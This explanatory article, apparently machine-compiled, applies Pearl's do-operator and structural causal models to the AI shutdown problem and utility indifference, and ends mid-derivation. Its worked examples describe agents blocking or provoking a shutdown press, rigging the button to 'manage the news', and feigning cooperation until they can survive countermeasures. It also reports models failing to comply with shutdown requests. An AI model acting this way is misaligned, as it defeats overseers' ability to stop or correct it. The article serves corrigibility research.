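# Pearl's do-operator and structural causal models as tools for computing counterfactuals in AI safety designs

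## Shutdown buttons, probability and causal diagrams

The do-operator is a mathematical tool for working out what would happen if someone set a variable to a chosen value. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, made it part of a framework of structural causal models, in which each variable has its own function that computes it from its direct causes. Epidemiologists, statisticians and social scientists use the framework to estimate the effects of treatments and policies. Some AI safety researchers use it to try to give an artificial agent a goal that leaves it no reason to interfere with its own shutdown button. Several of their designs define that goal by what would happen if the button were, or were not, pressed.

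If an agent is good at pursuing a goal and can foresee that people may stop it, it has a reason to prevent them from pressing its shutdown button whenever stopping would serve the goal less well. If the designers have made shutdown too attractive, the agent has a reason to get the button pressed. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent "corrigible" if it cooperates with attempts to correct it. Such an agent lets its programmers alter it or switch it off, does not manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair a broken safety measure (or at least reports it), and keeps correction possible when it builds further agents or rewrites itself. The shutdown problem, a small test case for corrigibility, is to design an agent that stops when someone presses the button, neither prevents nor causes the press, and otherwise does its job competently.

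### A robot with three options

Expected utility makes "well served" exact. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, higher for outcomes that rank higher by the agent's goal. The expected utility of an action is the average of these numbers, with each outcome weighted by its probability after that action, and an expected-utility maximiser takes the action with the highest average. Soares and colleagues use a scenario with three steps, in which the agent acts, observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and acts again. The expected utility of a first action a is then

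E[U ; a] = Σ p(o ; a) · U(a, o, a₂),

where the sum runs over the possible observations o, p(o ; a) is the probability of observing o after action a, and a₂ is the agent's best second action in the light of both.

Suppose the agent is a warehouse robot. Its utility is 10 for a day's work if nobody presses the button and c, a number the designers choose, for shutting down after a press. If the robot leaves the button alone, the programmers press it with probability 0.5. The robot can block the button, which lowers that probability to 0.1, or misbehave in plain view, which raises it to 0.9. Either action reduces the utility of a day's work from 10 to 9. The expected utility is therefore 0.5 · 10 + 0.5c for leaving the button alone, 0.9 · 9 + 0.1c for blocking it, and 0.1 · 9 + 0.9c for provoking a press.

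| Payoff for shutdown (c) | Leave alone | Block | Provoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 9 | 9.5 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

The agent prefers blocking whenever c is below 7.75 and provoking whenever c is above 10.25. Soares and colleagues prove more generally that an agent will prefer any action that makes a press less likely if the payoff for shutdown is low enough, and any action that makes a press more likely if that payoff is high enough, even when the action itself reduces utility.

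The range of safe values for c, between the two thresholds, shrinks as manipulation takes less utility from the robot, and it moves as circumstances change. If the tricks take away 0.1 rather than 1, the range runs only from 9.775 to 10.025. If the robot discovers halfway through the week that a day's work is now worth 30, and c is still 9, leaving the button alone yields 19.5 and blocking it yields 27. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that is at first indifferent to whether the button is pressed and then wins the lottery. A payoff fixed in advance does not adjust to such changes, so they turn to utility indifference, a design that recalculates the payoff so that the agent never gains by changing the odds of a press.

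The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved a theorem about this problem that does not require the agent to have a utility function, only to meet six conditions on its preferences and foresight. Thorstad (2026) restates the theorem in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. One condition is that the agent cares about the results of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself. An agent that meets all six conditions reliably prevents the press if it prefers what it expects without one, and reliably causes the press if it prefers what it expects after one. Thorstad notes that some natural replies deny the condition about tampering. He also objects to the informal argument that nearly any goal gives an agent a reason to survive. An agent may have several goals, including respect for human wishes, and even if survival helps with one of them, the agent may not favor survival once it weighs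 them all. This objection seems right. It does not change the arithmetic above, but it does affect how often real agents will fit the assumptions.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models a robot that is unsure of its own utility function and a human who knows it. If the human chooses rationally, the robot never has an incentive to disable the switch, because the human's decision to switch it off is evidence that its plan was bad. The result weakens if the robot thinks the human might choose badly. Soares and colleagues had already doubted that uncertainty would be enough, since the programmers might have made their mistake in the rule the agent uses to resolve it. They imagine an agent whose task is to maximise people's internal satisfaction. It would be uncertain whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

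Today's language models do not maximise a utility function that anyone has written down, but they sometimes fail to comply with shutdown requests. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted such requests into recorded programming and command-line sessions and gave seven current models a way to verify each one. In 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply in 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of cases on three sets of tasks, and the highest rate for any one model on one set was 11.7%. In a smaller run without any means of verification, the rates were mostly higher and reached 47.5% for that model.

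### What an unpressed button reveals

A designer who wants the robot to be indifferent to the button might program it to rate every plan by what it would be worth without a press. This instruction has an important ambiguity.

Conditional probability is one way to read it. The probability of y given x, written P(y | x), is the probability that both hold divided by the probability that x holds. In terms of frequencies, it is the share of cases with x in which y also occurred. The conditional expectation E(v | x) is the average of a quantity v over the cases with x.

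Suppose the robot's machinery has a hidden fault on 20 of every 100 days. A full day's running is worth 10 if the machinery is sound and −30 if it is faulty, because a faulty robot ruins stock. The programmers notice warning signs imperfectly, so they press the button on 16 of the 20 faulty days and on 4 of the 80 sound ones. That leaves 80 days without a press, 76 of them sound and 4 faulty. So P(fault | no press) is 4/80, or 0.05, and the expected value of a day given no press is 0.95 · 10 + 0.05 · (−30) = 8.

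If somebody disconnects the button, no press can occur even when the programmers notice a fault, so the absence of a press is no longer evidence that the machinery is sound. The machinery is as unreliable as before. Of 100 days, 80 are sound and 20 faulty, and the average value is 0.8 · 10 + 0.2 · (−30) = 2.

This calculation assumes that faults lead to presses and not the other way round, which the record of presses and faults does not show. A badly wired button that damages the machinery when someone presses it could produce the same record: 16 faulty days with a press, 4 without, and so on. Yet disconnecting that button would prevent most of the faults, and the average day would be worth 8. Pearl (2009) explains in *Causal inference in statistics* that we can't tell from the joint distribution of symptoms and diseases, the table of how often each combination occurs, whether curing the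 symptom would cure the disease, so we also need an assumption about what causes what.

Causal diagrams record such assumptions. A causal diagram is a directed acyclic graph, with a point for each variable and arrows from direct causes to their effects. "Acyclic" means that no route along the arrows leads back to its starting point. For the robot with sound wiring, there are three arrows, from fault to button, from fault to the value of the day, and from button to the value of the day. There is no arrow from button to fault. Pearl stresses that the assumptions lie in the missing arrows, because a missing arrow rules out a direct influence, whereas an arrow that is present only allows for one, of whatever strength.

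Outside robotics, too, one variable often affects both the "treatment" and the result. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, discusses farmers who decide for themselves which plots to fumigate against eelworms. Their choices depend on last year's eelworm population, which is related to this year's, so simply comparing yields on fumigated and unfumigated plots mixes the effect of the fumigant with the effect of the worms.

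*Human Control* (2023) defines a shutdown problem as one whose causal diagram contains a path from the agent's first decision to the human's instruction, then to the agent's second decision, to whether the agent shuts down, and to the human's utility. The agent solves the problem if the human's expected utility is at least zero, the neutral level. The first arrow in the path allows for manipulation, because the agent's first decision can affect the instruction the human gives.

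### Pearl's three kinds of question

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions into three levels by the information needed to answer them: association, intervention and counterfactuals. Association is about what seeing x tells us, such as what a symptom tells a doctor about a disease. Intervention is about what happens if we set x, such as whether my headache will go if I take an aspirin. Counterfactuals are about what would have happened in a particular case had x been different, such as whether a headache that went away after I took an aspirin would have gone anyway. The do-operator is Pearl's notation for intervention. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) uses the same three levels under the headings of seeing, doing and imagining.

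Pearl holds that information from one level is never enough, by itself, to answer a question on a higher level. Sales data do not show what will happen if a shop doubles its price, because past price rises happened for their own reasons and customers may react differently to this one. A controlled trial also does not show what would have happened to a particular patient without the drug, because nobody can rerun the trial on someone who has already taken it. Answering that question requires knowing the functions that generate the outcome, or at least some of their properties.

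The robot's button gives a different expected value for each kind of question. If one sees that nobody has pressed it, the day's expected value is 8. If one sets it so that nobody can press it, the expected value is 2. The third question is counterfactual: what would yesterday, when the programmers did press the button, have been worth if they had not? The press is evidence of a fault, since 16 of every 20 days with a press are faulty, and the fault would have been there with or without the press. The expected value is therefore 0.2 · 10 + 0.8 · (−30) = −22. The true value for yesterday is either 10 or −30, and −22 is the average of the two weighted by their probabilities. The three results are consistent, since 80 days at 8 and 20 days at −22 average 2.

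If the designer tells the robot to rate plans by their worth without a press, and the robot uses the conditional expectation, it can raise its rating by rigging the button to go off by itself on every faulty day. All the days without a press are then sound, so the conditional expectation rises from 8 to 10, even though there are as many faults as before. Soares and colleagues found this flaw in their own version of utility indifference and likened it to "managing the news", a phrase from the philosopher David Lewis. They suggested that counterfactual rather than conditional reasoning might fix it, but left the details to later work. Counterfactual reasoning does fix it in this example, because with the button set to stay unpressed, a day is worth 2 on average whether or not the robot has rigged the wiring. The robot therefore has no reason to rig it.

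Some designs instead update the robot's utility as events happen and, after a press, credit the robot with what it lost because of the press. The average of 2 does not work as this credit, because the robot can gain by steering presses onto its worst days. Suppose every day with a press earns a flat credit of 2. Without rigging, the robot averages 0.8 · 8 + 0.2 · 2 = 6.8 a day. If it arranges for the presses to fall only on the 20 faulty days, it averages 0.8 · 10 + 0.2 · 2 = 8.4. A credit equal to what that day would have brought without the press removes the gain, because each day then counts for the same amount with or without a press. But computing that credit means answering a counterfactual question about a single case, the kind of question that requires the most from the framework's user.

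### Where the framework comes from

The geneticist Sewall Wright drew the first causal diagrams in the 1920s, under the name of path analysis. He could write an equation in which a symptom equals some multiple of a disease plus other factors, but the same equation can be rearranged as if the symptom produced the disease, so he added arrows to show the direction. Economists then developed systems of equations in which each equation stands for a separate mechanism. Heckman and Pinto (2015), in *Causal Analysis After Haavelmo*, regard Trygve Haavelmo's papers of 1943 and 1944 as the first rigorous treatment of causality, and Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, credits Haavelmo with being the first to see that economic models could guide policy. In 1960 Robert Strotz and Herman Wold proposed representing an intervention on a variable by wiping out its equation.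 Pearl combined this idea with directed graphs in his papers of the 1990s, where he at first wrote set(x) for the operation, and gave the full theory in his book *Causality* (2000; second edition 2009).

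## How do(x) builds a sub-model and what is computed in it

The do-operator replaces the equation for one variable with a constant, much as Strotz and Wold proposed. A structural causal model supplies the remaining equations and the probabilities needed to compute a number from the result. It consists of a set of variables, a function that computes each variable from its direct causes and a background variable, and a probability distribution over the background variables.

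A background variable is an input whose value is determined outside the model. Pearl regards these inputs as part of physical reality, like genes or economic circumstances, even when nobody can measure them. They therefore differ from regression error terms, which are uncorrelated with the predictors by definition. Two background variables may well be correlated if something outside the model influences both.

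### The danger and the button

The example that runs through the following pages is an invention and comes from no published source. On any given day a robot either runs into danger (D = 1) or does not (D = 0). Its programmers either press the shutdown button (B = 1) or leave it alone (B = 0). V is the value of the day. The model has three functions:

D = U₁

B = D if U₂ = 0, and 1 − D if U₂ = 1

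V = 0 if B = 1; if B = 0, then −100 under danger and 10 otherwise

The background variables U₁ and U₂ are independent, and each equals 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. U₁ stands for whatever causes the danger. U₂ stands for whatever makes the programmers misjudge the situation, such as a distraction or a false alarm, and it flips their response when it equals 1. They therefore press the button with probability 0.9 if there is danger and 0.1 if there is none. V needs no background variable because D and B determine it.

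Each equation is an instruction for computing the left side from the right side, so one may not rearrange it. *How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge* (2025) defines a solution of a model as an assignment of values that satisfies all its equations. If the causal diagram has no loops, every setting of the background variables gives exactly one solution. In the robot's model, one computes D first, then B, then V. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) uses the term "causal world" for a model together with one setting of its background variables. The robot's model has four such worlds, or four kinds of day, and its only source of randomness is which kind of day occurs.

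### Replacing the button's function

To apply do(B = 0), one replaces the function for B by the constant 0 and leaves the functions for D and V as they were. The result is this sub-model:

D = U₁

B = 0

V = −100 if D = 1, and 10 if D = 0

The probabilities of U₁ and U₂ stay the same too. Pearl defines the probability of an outcome given do(x) as its ordinary probability in the sub-model. The interventional expectation E(v | do(x)) is likewise an ordinary average taken in the sub-model.

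The table shows the four kinds of day. V is the day's value in the original model, and V₀ is its value in the sub-model, where the button stays unpressed.

| U₁ | U₂ | Probability | Danger | Press | V | V₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.81 | no | no | 10 | 10 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.09 | no | yes | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.09 | yes | yes | 0 | −100 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | yes | no | −100 | −100 |

The probability-weighted average of the last column is E(V | do(B = 0)) = 0.9 · 10 + 0.1 · (−100) = −1.

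E(V | B = 0) uses the original model, restricted to the days on which nobody pressed the button (the first and last rows). These rows have a total probability of 0.82, so the conditional expectation is (0.81 · 10 + 0.01 · (−100)) / 0.82 = 8.66. Only 1 in 82 of these days is dangerous, compared with 1 in 10 when something forces the button to stay unpressed, because the programmers usually notice danger and press the button.

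In the causal diagram, do(B = 0) deletes the arrow from danger to button. This deletion is only the part of the operation that the diagram shows. Pearl (2020), in *On Imbens's Comparison of Two Approaches to Empirical Economics*, describes the diagram as a qualitative abstraction of the functions, listing only the inputs of each.

A common measure of an effect is the difference between two interventional expectations. Pressing the button every day yields 0 and never pressing it yields −1, so the effect of pressing is an improvement of 1. Anyone who merely compares the recorded days will conclude that pressing does great harm, since days with a press are worth 0 and days without one are worth 8.66 on average. (Letting the programmers decide is better than either fixed policy. It yields 7.1 a day, the average of the V column.)

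Observing no press and forcing no press give different expectations only because of the arrow from danger to button. If the programmers instead pressed at random on 18% of days, whatever the danger, the days without a press would be a fair sample of all days, and both expectations would be −1. Randomised trials rely on the same fact. When chance alone decides who receives a treatment, the expected outcome among those who received it is the same as the expected outcome if everyone were given it.

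The statisticians David Cox and Nanny Wermuth have doubted that "a virtual intervention on a probability distribution" accurately represents an intervention in the real world. Pearl replied on his blog in 2015 that the do-operator acts on a model of how the data come about, not on a probability distribution. The badly wired button described earlier supports him, since it can produce the same record of presses and faults as a sound one, but disconnecting it has a different effect.

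### The same product with one factor missing

It is often possible to compute an interventional expectation without writing down any functions. Every causal diagram without loops comes with a way of splitting the joint distribution into factors, one for each variable, where each factor is the probability of that variable given its direct causes. For the robot, the probability of a combination of danger, press and value is

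P(d, b, v) = P(d) · P(b | d) · P(v | d, b).

After do(B = 0), the button no longer responds to danger, so the factor P(b | d) has no role left. One removes it and puts B = 0 into the factors that remain:

P(d, v | do(B = 0)) = P(d) · P(v | d, B = 0).

This is the truncated factorisation. In general, for variables v₁ to vₙ with direct causes pa₁ to paₙ, the joint distribution is the product of the factors P(vᵢ | paᵢ). The distribution under do(x) is the same product without the factor for X, and with X set to x in the remaining factors. Summing over danger gives an expected value of 0.1 · (−100) + 0.9 · 10 = −1, as before.

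Conditioning keeps the factor and rescales the result:

P(d, v | B = 0) = P(d) · [P(B = 0 | d) / P(B = 0)] · P(v | d, B = 0).

The term in square brackets accounts for the whole difference between 8.66 and −1. It equals 0.1/0.82, or about 0.12, when there is danger and 0.9/0.82, or about 1.10, when there is none. Conditioning therefore cuts the weight of the dangerous days from 0.1 to about 0.012, while the do-operator leaves it at 0.1.

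The formula holds when the diagram has no loops and the background variables are independent of one another. Pearl notes that Peter Spirtes and his colleagues presented it in 1993 as the "Manipulation Theorem", and that it is implicit in a formula the epidemiologist James Robins published in 1987.

The independence of the background variables matters because a modeller can easily lose it by leaving out a variable. Suppose a modeller records only presses and values, and draws a single arrow from button to value. Danger is now among the unexplained influences on both, so the two background variables are correlated. If the modeller overlooks this and applies the truncated factorisation, the joint distribution P(b) · P(v | b) reduces to P(v | B = 0), which gives an expected value of 8.66. The definition in terms of the sub-model still gives −1, provided that the model includes the correlation,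 because replacing the function for B does not change the joint distribution of the background variables. So the sub-model defines E(v | do(x)), and the truncated factorisation is a way of computing it that works under certain conditions. Estimating the result from data when some variables are missing is a separate problem.

### Changing one mechanism and leaving the others

Probability theory does not guarantee that the functions for D and V stay the same when the function for B changes, so this has to be assumed about the world. Pearl follows the economists Herbert Simon and Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1953 treated equations as structural only if they are autonomous, meaning that each stays the same when the form of another changes. He therefore treats each function as a mechanism, a separate process that someone could tamper with on its own. *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (2013),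 which Pearl first presented in 1994, adopts the convention that each function remains constant unless someone specifically alters it. The paper also adds a variable to the diagram to represent the alteration. The variable's value is "idle" when the usual function applies and do(x′) when an outside force sets X to x′.

The assumption could easily fail for the robot. If the programmers learn that somebody has disconnected the button, they might keep the robot away from riskier jobs, lowering the probability of danger from 0.1 to 0.05. The average day would then be worth 0.05 · (−100) + 0.95 · 10 = 4.5. The sub-model's −1 would still be the correct value of E(V | do(B = 0)), but it would be a poor prediction of what happens after this disconnection, which changes the function for danger as well as the function for the button. A modeller could fix this by adding the programmers' knowledge to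 the model as another variable. The function for danger would then stay the same, and only its input would change.

Philosophers usually call this property modularity. *A Theory of Structural Determination* proposes an account of what makes a structural equation correct, and under that account any correct model is modular. Someone must still find out whether a given model is correct. If disconnecting the button changes how often danger arises, for example, the account implies that the three-function model was incorrect.

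### What a press shows about the day

A press is evidence of danger, because half of all days with a press are dangerous, compared with one in ten days overall. So if the programmers pressed the button today, neither 8.66 nor −1 is the right figure for what today would have been worth if they had not.

Pearl's method for such single-case counterfactuals has three steps, and their order matters.

The first step, abduction, updates the probabilities of the background variables on the evidence. Only the two middle rows of the table contain a press. Each had a probability of 0.09, so after the update each has a probability of 0.5. Either there was danger and the programmers judged correctly, or there was none and they erred. U₁ and U₂ were independent before the update, but now exactly one of them equals 1, so one has to update their joint distribution rather than each variable separately.

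The next step, action, applies do(B = 0), which gives the same sub-model as before. This step must follow the update because B is always 0 in the sub-model, so one could not condition on an observed press there.

The last step is prediction, in which one computes V in the sub-model with the updated probabilities: 0.5 · (−100) + 0.5 · 10 = −45. As a formula,

E(V₀ | B = 1) = Σ P(u | B = 1) · V₀(u),

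where u runs over the settings of the background variables. *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (2026) gives the general version, an average over the background variables after updating on any evidence whatever. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* describes the same kind of quantity as the distribution of an outcome under do(x) among units whose observed treatment was x′.

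The condition "B = 1" does not contradict the subscript in V₀, because the condition describes the original model, in which the press happened, and V₀ is the value of V in the sub-model, without the press. Both models have the same setting of the background variables. Pearl identifies an individual case with that setting, because the laws are the same for every case and only the background conditions differ.

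The more one knows about a case, the fewer rows remain to average over. If the programmers also report that there was danger today, only the third row remains, and the day would have been worth −100 without the press. If they report a false alarm, it would have been worth 10. Pearl sees no deep divide between claims about populations and claims about single events, since both come from the same calculation with different amounts of evidence.

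The method also specifies what "if they had not pressed" means. In conversation, someone might reason that if the programmers had not pressed, there was probably no danger. Philosophers call this backtracking, because it revises the past to explain the imagined change. The do-operator avoids this by setting the button to "not pressed" and leaving the danger as it was. *A Theory of Structural Determination* treats the absence of backtracking as a minimum requirement for a counterfactual to count as causal. This is clearly the right reading for a shutdown button, because the purpose of the question is to find out what the press prevented.

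All three numbers come from the same procedure. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) points out that skipping the action step gives an ordinary conditional probability, and skipping the abduction step gives an interventional one. Updating on B = 0 without intervening gives 8.66, and applying do(B = 0) without any evidence gives −1. *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned Structural Causal Models* (2023) distinguishes interventional from counterfactual questions by the distribution of the background variables, which is the prior for an interventional question and the updated distribution for a counterfactual one.

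*A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) describes interventional questions as typically prospective and counterfactual ones as typically retrospective. For example, someone wondering in the morning whether to disconnect the button should expect −1, while someone asking in the evening, after a press, what the press prevented should use −45.

### The twin network

In a large model, listing all the settings of the background variables soon becomes impractical. The twin-network method combines the three steps into a single calculation by putting the actual and imagined cases in one diagram. *Counterfactual Reasoning*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, explains how to build the diagram.

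For the robot, one adds a second button B′ that has no causes, and a second value V′ that depends on D and B′ in the same way as V depends on D and B. Danger does not depend on the button, so both halves of the diagram share it. Conditioning on both B = 1, which happened, and B′ = 0, which is imagined, gives V′ an expected value of −45. Since this is ordinary conditioning in an ordinary probabilistic network, any standard algorithm for such networks can compute this value. The method also works when the evidence does not conflict with the imagined change. For example, one can ask what the day would have been worth without a press after learning only that a visitor saw danger, and not whether anyone pressed.

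The textbook requires the network to consist of deterministic functions with random inputs because conditional probabilities alone sometimes don't determine the answer to a counterfactual question. For example, we might ask whether programmers who pressed on a day with danger would have pressed if there had been no danger. In the model above, U₂ must have been 0 on such a day, so they would certainly not have pressed.

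Suppose the programmers instead respond correctly on 80% of days, press regardless of danger on 10%, and never press on 10%. They still press with probability 0.9 under danger and 0.1 without it, and the values 8.66, −1 and −45 do not change. But on a day with danger and a press, the probability that they would have pressed even without danger is now 0.1/0.9, or one in nine.

*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns that counterfactual answers depend strongly on exactly how the background variables enter the model. It also stresses that the three steps define what a counterfactual is in such a model, so the model has no separate standard for checking the result. *Counterfactual Probabilities*, by Alexander Balke and Pearl, shows that when the functions are unknown, one can compute an exact answer from a prior probability over the mechanisms, but only bounds from conditional probabilities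 alone. Here the bounds are 0 and 1/9, and each of the two versions of the programmers gives one of them. It is disputed whether anyone can have good grounds for choosing between the two versions.

### Why the three numbers must fit together

Nobody presses the button on 82% of days, and somebody presses it on 18%. If one weights the first and third numbers accordingly, the result is the second:

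0.82 · 8.66 + 0.18 · (−45) = 7.1 − 8.1 = −1.

This would hold with other numbers too. Each of the four kinds of day has a definite value of V₀, the value of the day when the button is forced to stay unpressed. The average of V₀ over all days is, by definition, E(V | do(B = 0)). It equals the average over days without a press plus the average over days with one, each weighted by how often such days occur. On days with a press, the average of V₀ is −45.

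On days without a press, V₀ equals V, as the first and last rows of the table show. The original function already produced B = 0 on those days, so replacing it with the constant 0 changes nothing. This is the consistency rule. In Pearl's illustration, a person who chose a treatment and recovered would also have recovered if assigned it. In a structural causal model, the rule follows from how the sub-model is built, while statisticians who take counterfactual quantities as their starting point have to assume it.

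One can solve the identity for the third number: (−1 − 7.1) / 0.18 = −45. With records of how days without a press turn out, and an experiment showing how days turn out with the button disconnected, one could calculate the average loss that presses prevent without knowing any of the functions. This works because the button has only two positions and the question concerns an average over all days with a press. It would not determine whether the programmers would have pressed the button on a particular day if there had been no danger.

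### Replacing a function with another function

Fixing a variable at a constant is the simplest intervention, but often not the most realistic. An engineer working on a shutdown button is more likely to improve its sensor or damage its wiring than to hold it in one position forever. We can model these changes the same way, by replacing the function for B with a new one, leaving everything else unchanged, and computing in the resulting model. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) calls this a soft intervention. The usual do(x), which it calls a hard intervention, is the special case in which the new function is constant.

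Suppose an engineer installs a perfect sensor that presses the button exactly when there is danger. *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2026) calls this a conditional intervention, since it sets a variable to a chosen function of other variables. Dangerous days are now worth 0 and all others 10, so the average is 0.9 · 10 = 9, up from 7.1.

A stochastic intervention draws the variable from a chosen distribution instead of setting it to a fixed value. If a machine presses the button at random on 18% of days, the average is 0.18 · 0 + 0.82 · (−1) = −0.82. The programmers pressed it just as often and averaged 7.1, so nearly all of the button's value comes from the correlation between pressing and danger.

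The diagram has to change along with the function. The rule in *Credible Bounds for Causal Quantities with Continuous Outcomes* (2026) is to delete the arrows from the variable's old causes, add arrows from its new ones, and make sure that no loop arises. For example, an engineer could not make today's press depend on V in this model, because V already depends on the press. The sensor would have to respond to something earlier.

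Some interventions modify the old function without discarding it. *Causal Abstraction* has a separate term, "interventionals", for replacements that can depend on the previous mechanism. For example, a faulty relay might lose half of all presses at random. The relay makes no difference on days when nobody presses, so those days still contribute 7.1 to the average. Somebody presses on 18% of days, and half of those presses fail. Each failure turns a day worth 0 into one worth −45 on average, so the expected value is 7.1 + 0.09 · (−45) = 3.05. If the relay loses every press, the expected value falls to 7.1 + 0.18 · (−45) = −1, which is the result of do(B = 0).

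## Utility indifference and its correction term

An agent that can rewire its button, or influence the people who press it, can change how often and on which days it is pressed. Utility indifference aims to remove the incentive to do this by compensating the agent after a press for the work it can no longer do. The first versions used only conditional probabilities, and the do-operator was introduced later as a possible fix.

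### Armstrong's detonator

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined an AI whose motives nobody fully understands and a guard who can detonate explosives to destroy it. The AI could defeat this precaution by taking control of the explosives or the guard. If it valued being blown up as highly as defecting successfully, it would have no reason to do this. But the designers can't simply write this value into its utility function without knowing how much the AI values a successful defection. If they knew that, they would set the value of defection to zero or lower and wouldn't need the explosives.

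His solution takes the value from the AI's own estimates. A random event X, such as a quantum measurement, sits between the detonator and the explosives. It almost always comes out as 1, which sets them off, and very rarely as 0, which does not. The formula leaves the utility of every world with X = 0 as it was. In a world w with X = 1, it replaces the utility u(w) by

u(w) − E(u | h, X = 1) + E(u | h, X = 0),

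where h is the history of that world up to X. Suppose that, given some history, the AI expects 50 if the explosives fail and −20 if they go off. The formula adds 70 to every world with that history and an explosion, so these worlds also average 50. The AI now gains nothing by changing the odds of an explosion, and the designers have not needed to understand u.

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, restated the idea using a shutdown signal that travels along a wire and has a tiny chance of getting lost. He also extended it from stopping an agent to correcting one. When the programmers replace the utility function u with v, the agent receives v, minus the value it expects from v if the change goes through, plus the value it would have expected from u if the signal had failed.

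Armstrong argues against simply making the AI believe that nobody will ever press the button, because such a belief is hard to define and planting a falsehood in a potential superintelligence could have unpredictable effects. A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *AI indifference through utility manipulation* pointed out that an indifferent AI would behave the same way as one with that false belief. An indifferent AI plans as if the explosives were certain to fail. The commenter therefore expected it to keep feigning cooperation until it could survive every other countermeasure too, and Armstrong conceded that the explosives might make little difference.

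### Normal utility and shutdown utility

Soares and colleagues, including Armstrong, adapted the idea to their three-step scenario, starting from two utility functions. The normal utility U_N is the programmers' first attempt to write down their goals, and it may contain mistakes. The shutdown utility U_S rates how well the agent has shut down, including whether any machines it built have stopped.

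Four of the five requirements for the combined function U restate the shutdown problem, with the agent's job now defined as maximising U_N. The other requires U to favor building subagents and successors only insofar as these also obey shutdown commands. Soares and colleagues assume that somebody can write down U_S, an assumption they call unrealistic. For example, an agent halfway through constructing a building could endanger people nearby if it stopped its heavy machinery at once, but it might need days to take everything apart.

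Their proposal is

U(a₁, o, a₂) = U_N(a₁, o, a₂) if the observation o contains no press,

U(a₁, o, a₂) = U_S(a₁, o, a₂) + f(a₁) if it contains one.

The correction term f depends on the agent's first action:

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press ; a₁] − E[U_S | press ; a₁].

The first part of the correction term is a bonus that compensates the agent for the normal utility it has lost, so the agent has no reason to prevent a press of the shutdown button. The second part is a penalty that cancels what the agent expects to get from shutting down, so the agent has no reason to seek a press.

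The correction term f is well defined, even though its definition looks circular. The expectations in it depend on the agent's second action, which depends on U, which contains f. But f is the same for every second action, so adding it does not change which one is best. After a press, the agent therefore chooses as if it had U_S alone. Its second action can be found without knowing f, and f can then be calculated from that action.

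To find what the agent maximises with its first action a, one takes the two cases in turn. Without a press, its expected utility is E[U_N | no press ; a]. With a press, it is

E[U_S | press ; a] + E[U_N | no press ; a] − E[U_S | press ; a] = E[U_N | no press ; a].

The two cases have the same expected value, so their probabilities drop out:

E[U ; a] = E[U_N | no press ; a].

The warehouse robot from the beginning could block the button or provoke a press, either of which would lower its utility by 1. With the correction term, its expected utility is 10 if it leaves the button alone and 9 if it does either of these, whatever the probability of a press. If a day's work becomes worth 30, the figures become 30 and 29, because the utility assigned to shutdown now adjusts to the robot's circumstances.

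### Managing the news

The robot's tricks changed how often the programmers pressed the button, but not which days they pressed it on. An agent that chooses the days can still make the evidence look better without improving the outcome, as the robot with the rigged button could. In an example from Soares and colleagues, a coin toss is worth 10 on heads and 0 on tails, and the agent builds a small arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. This raises E[U_N | no press] from 5 to 10, because the button now goes unpressed only when the coin lands heads.

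This incentive could do serious damage outside a coin-tossing game. An agent that can't reach its own button might commit to doing something destructive whenever events turn out worse than it expected, so that the programmers press the button. Conversely, if the programmers would stop the agent on hearing news that is very good according to U_N, the agent has a reason to change how they react.

Soares and colleagues suggested a counterfactual repair. Pearl's framework has two candidate quantities for it, the interventional expectation and the single-case counterfactual, but only one of them works.

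### Leave or rig

The following example, proof and lottery calculation do not come from a published source. A fair coin decides whether the agent's work goes well, with U_N = 10, or badly, with U_N = 0. Shutdown has utility U_S = 0. The agent can leave the button alone, in which case the programmers press it at random half the time, or rig it to trigger exactly when the work goes badly. Rigging the button carries no utility penalty and does not affect the work.

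| Basis of the correction | Credit after a press (leave) | Total (leave) | Credit after a press (rig) | Total (rig) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional expectation | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Interventional expectation | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Single-case counterfactual | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

A rigged button stays unpressed only when the work goes well, so the conditional correction from the 2015 paper raises the credit to 10, and the agent scores 10 in both cases.

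The interventional expectation E(U_N | do(no press)) is 5 whether or not the agent rigs the button, because the coin is fair either way. The credit therefore stays at 5, but the agent still gains by rigging the button. It gets 10 when the work goes well and a credit of 5 instead of 0 when the work goes badly, for an average of 7.5. The warehouse robot could exploit its flat credit in the same way.

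The single-case correction credits the agent with what the work would have been worth without a press, given that a press occurred. Under "rig", a press means that the work went badly. The abduction step accounts for this before do(no press) changes the button, so the credit is 0 and the total is 0.5 · 10 + 0.5 · 0 = 5. Under "leave", a press gives no information about the work, so the credit stays at 5.

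This result holds in general. Let N₀ be the value that U_N takes in the sub-model where the button stays unpressed and the agent goes on working. The new correction term is

f(a) = E[N₀ | press ; a] − E[U_S | press ; a].

After a press, the agent's expected utility is E[U_S | press ; a] + f(a), which equals E[N₀ | press ; a]. Without a press it is E[U_N | no press ; a]. By the consistency rule, this equals E[N₀ | no press ; a]. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

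E[U ; a] = P(no press ; a) · E[N₀ | no press ; a] + P(press ; a) · E[N₀ | press ; a] = E[N₀ ; a].

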